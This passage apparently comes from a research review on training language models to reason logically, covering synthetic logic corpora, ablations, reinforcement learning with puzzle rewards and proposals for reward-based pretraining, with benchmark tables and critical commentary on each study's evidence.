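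The logic warm-up did help on 17 other language tasks, which cover word forms, string manipulation, reading comprehension and combinations of these. The network that had it averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% after brackets, 76.8% after algorithms and 77.3% with no warm-up. It also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the network without a warm-up. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up network reached 80%, which may favour those networks over the one without a warm-up but doesn't obviously explain the logic warm-up's lead over the other warm-ups. The experiment controls the data well but doesn't test logical inference in English, so it is still unknown whether a network that starts with derivations makes better inferences after learning the language.

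### Teaching rules to a model that already knows English

Adding logic after pretraining avoids the problem of transfer to English, because the model can already read English. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) briefly trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on 100,000 generated deductions, written in English with random content. The corpus, a successor to FLD, uses about 50 rules and deductions of up to eight steps. It also includes near misses, in which a premise lacks something the conclusion needs. The model has to write out the steps.

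Llama 3.1 70B had already been pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens, yet it failed some very simple problems. Given six short statements, including that cats are afraid of sheep and that Jessica is a cat, it couldn't infer that Jessica is afraid of sheep until it had the extra training. The table shows average scores on groups of benchmarks that don't include the training corpora.

| Benchmarks | 8 billion weights, before | after | 70 billion weights, before | after |
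|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Coding | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Everyday inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

Logic scores improved the most, while scores on knowledge-heavy questions ("other") barely changed, as one would expect if the corpus taught inference but no facts. Results varied widely across individual benchmarks. The score on one test of everyday inference rose from 45.8% to 51.3% in the larger model, while the score on another fell from 82.6% to 82.3%.

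To see which features mattered, Morishita and colleagues removed one at a time and retrained the smaller model. They concluded that every feature was indispensable, but the logic scores don't fully bear this out:

| Corpus | Logic score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.2 |
| No near misses | 49.9 |
| Two rules instead of about 50 | 50.4 |
| One step only | 51.5 |
| 100 words instead of about 100,000 | 52.2 |
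| One phrasing for each formula | 52.2 |

Reducing the vocabulary or the variety of phrasing left the logic score unchanged. Including a variety of rules and examples of when a conclusion doesn't follow improved it. Because only one feature changed at a time, this is some of the best controlled evidence that training data can supply rules of inference. But these effects are small compared with the total gain of 9.4 points, so most of the gain must come from something that all versions of the training data share.

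Part of that may be practice at writing out deductions, but such practice doesn't always help. Training on Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker problems raised the larger model's logic score by 4.0 points, but training on PARARULE-Plus, another set of English rule problems, raised it by only 0.3. The two corpora look the same on every feature that Morishita and colleagues list, so the list doesn't include everything that makes such data useful.

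They also found that the training made the models worse without an optimiser that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, probably because invented facts displaced real ones. Smaller models can also gain from synthetic problems. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen 3 model on generated problems that mix logic and arithmetic raised its score on FOLIO, a human-written logic dataset, by 10.2 points.

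### Rewards for correct answers

In the experiments so far, models learned by predicting given text. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead, so the model had to find its own solutions. The researchers collected 35 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Boolean expressions and stories about liars and truth-tellers, and wrote a program for each kind to check the answers. A response received a reward of 1 if it had the required format and a correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

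Their most useful comparison is between two copies of the pretrained Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, both trained further for the same number of steps. One was trained on mathematics and coding, and the other on mathematics, coding and the puzzles.

| Benchmark | Mathematics and coding | The same, plus logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (logic and other puzzles) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
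| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

Only the puzzle data differed in this comparison. The largest gain is on BBEH, from which Liu and colleagues took some of their puzzle types. They made sure that no test problem appeared in training, but practice on the same kinds of puzzle still helps. The much smaller gains on coding, mathematics and science are better evidence of a general benefit. Many of the puzzles, such as sorting words and counting objects, have little to do with entailment.

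Before training, this model solved 1.6% of the puzzles in the validation set, while a version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions solved 12%. Here too, part of any improvement over the untrained model therefore comes from learning the response format.

Liu and colleagues left out eight kinds of problem because the smaller model, with 7 billion weights, never solved one, even after the researchers made them easier. A lack of successes to reward is also the main obstacle to a more radical proposal.

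### The case for rewards from the start

Researchers at MIT and Harvard argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) that training shouldn't begin with predicting text, because most text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model that reads "5 + 3 = 8" many times can learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. The researchers suspect that later reinforcement learning can't fully undo such habits. They propose training models from random weights with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks first.

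Han and colleagues draw an analogy with Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero, which started from random play, became stronger. To isolate the effect of learning from human games first, they trained programs on a small 9 × 9 board. The program that learned only from rewards won every game against one that only imitated strong human players. Against programs that imitated people first and then learned from rewards, it won 66% or 92% of the games, depending on how strongly a penalty kept the other program close to its original style.

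The penalty is a weak point in the argument. Han and colleagues expect that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of program would eventually play equally well, so their experiment tests the penalty as much as the human games. They reply that the penalty is hard to avoid in language models, because models trained without it tend to drift into gibberish that still earns a reward.

Han and colleagues' experiment with a language model doesn't test pretraining either, because both versions they compared started from pretrained weights. They asked Qwen, with 1.5 billion weights, to pick out a vector at right angles to a given one. The pretrained model got 89% of the test questions right. Reinforcement learning raised this to 93%, but the model ended at 80% when they first fine-tuned it on answers without reasoning. This shows that such fine-tuning can hurt generalisation.

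Han and colleagues acknowledge that a network choosing tokens at random would almost never earn a reward. With about 40,000 tokens to choose from at each position, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. They propose starting with puzzles that use only a few symbols, then gradually enlarging the vocabulary. They leave open which puzzles to use and how to carry the skills over to language. Training on new attempts also takes much more computation than training on stored text, and narrow puzzles may teach habits that don't transfer.

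They suggest transferring the network by keeping its inner layers and replacing the ones that handle the vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues later did this with logical derivations, but they trained their network to predict the next step, without rewards.

Other researchers have added rewards to ordinary text instead. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token and earns a reward if the prediction is right. *RLP* (2025) gives a graded reward, which is the amount by which the written reasoning raises the log-probability of the token that actually comes next:

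reward = log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log p(next token | text)

This method needs no program to check answers, so any document can serve as training data. It raised the average score of a pretrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights by 19% across eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. But it starts in the last phase of pretraining, after the model has learned to predict text. It therefore avoids the problem of the first reward and does not test Han and colleagues' hypothesis about random weights.
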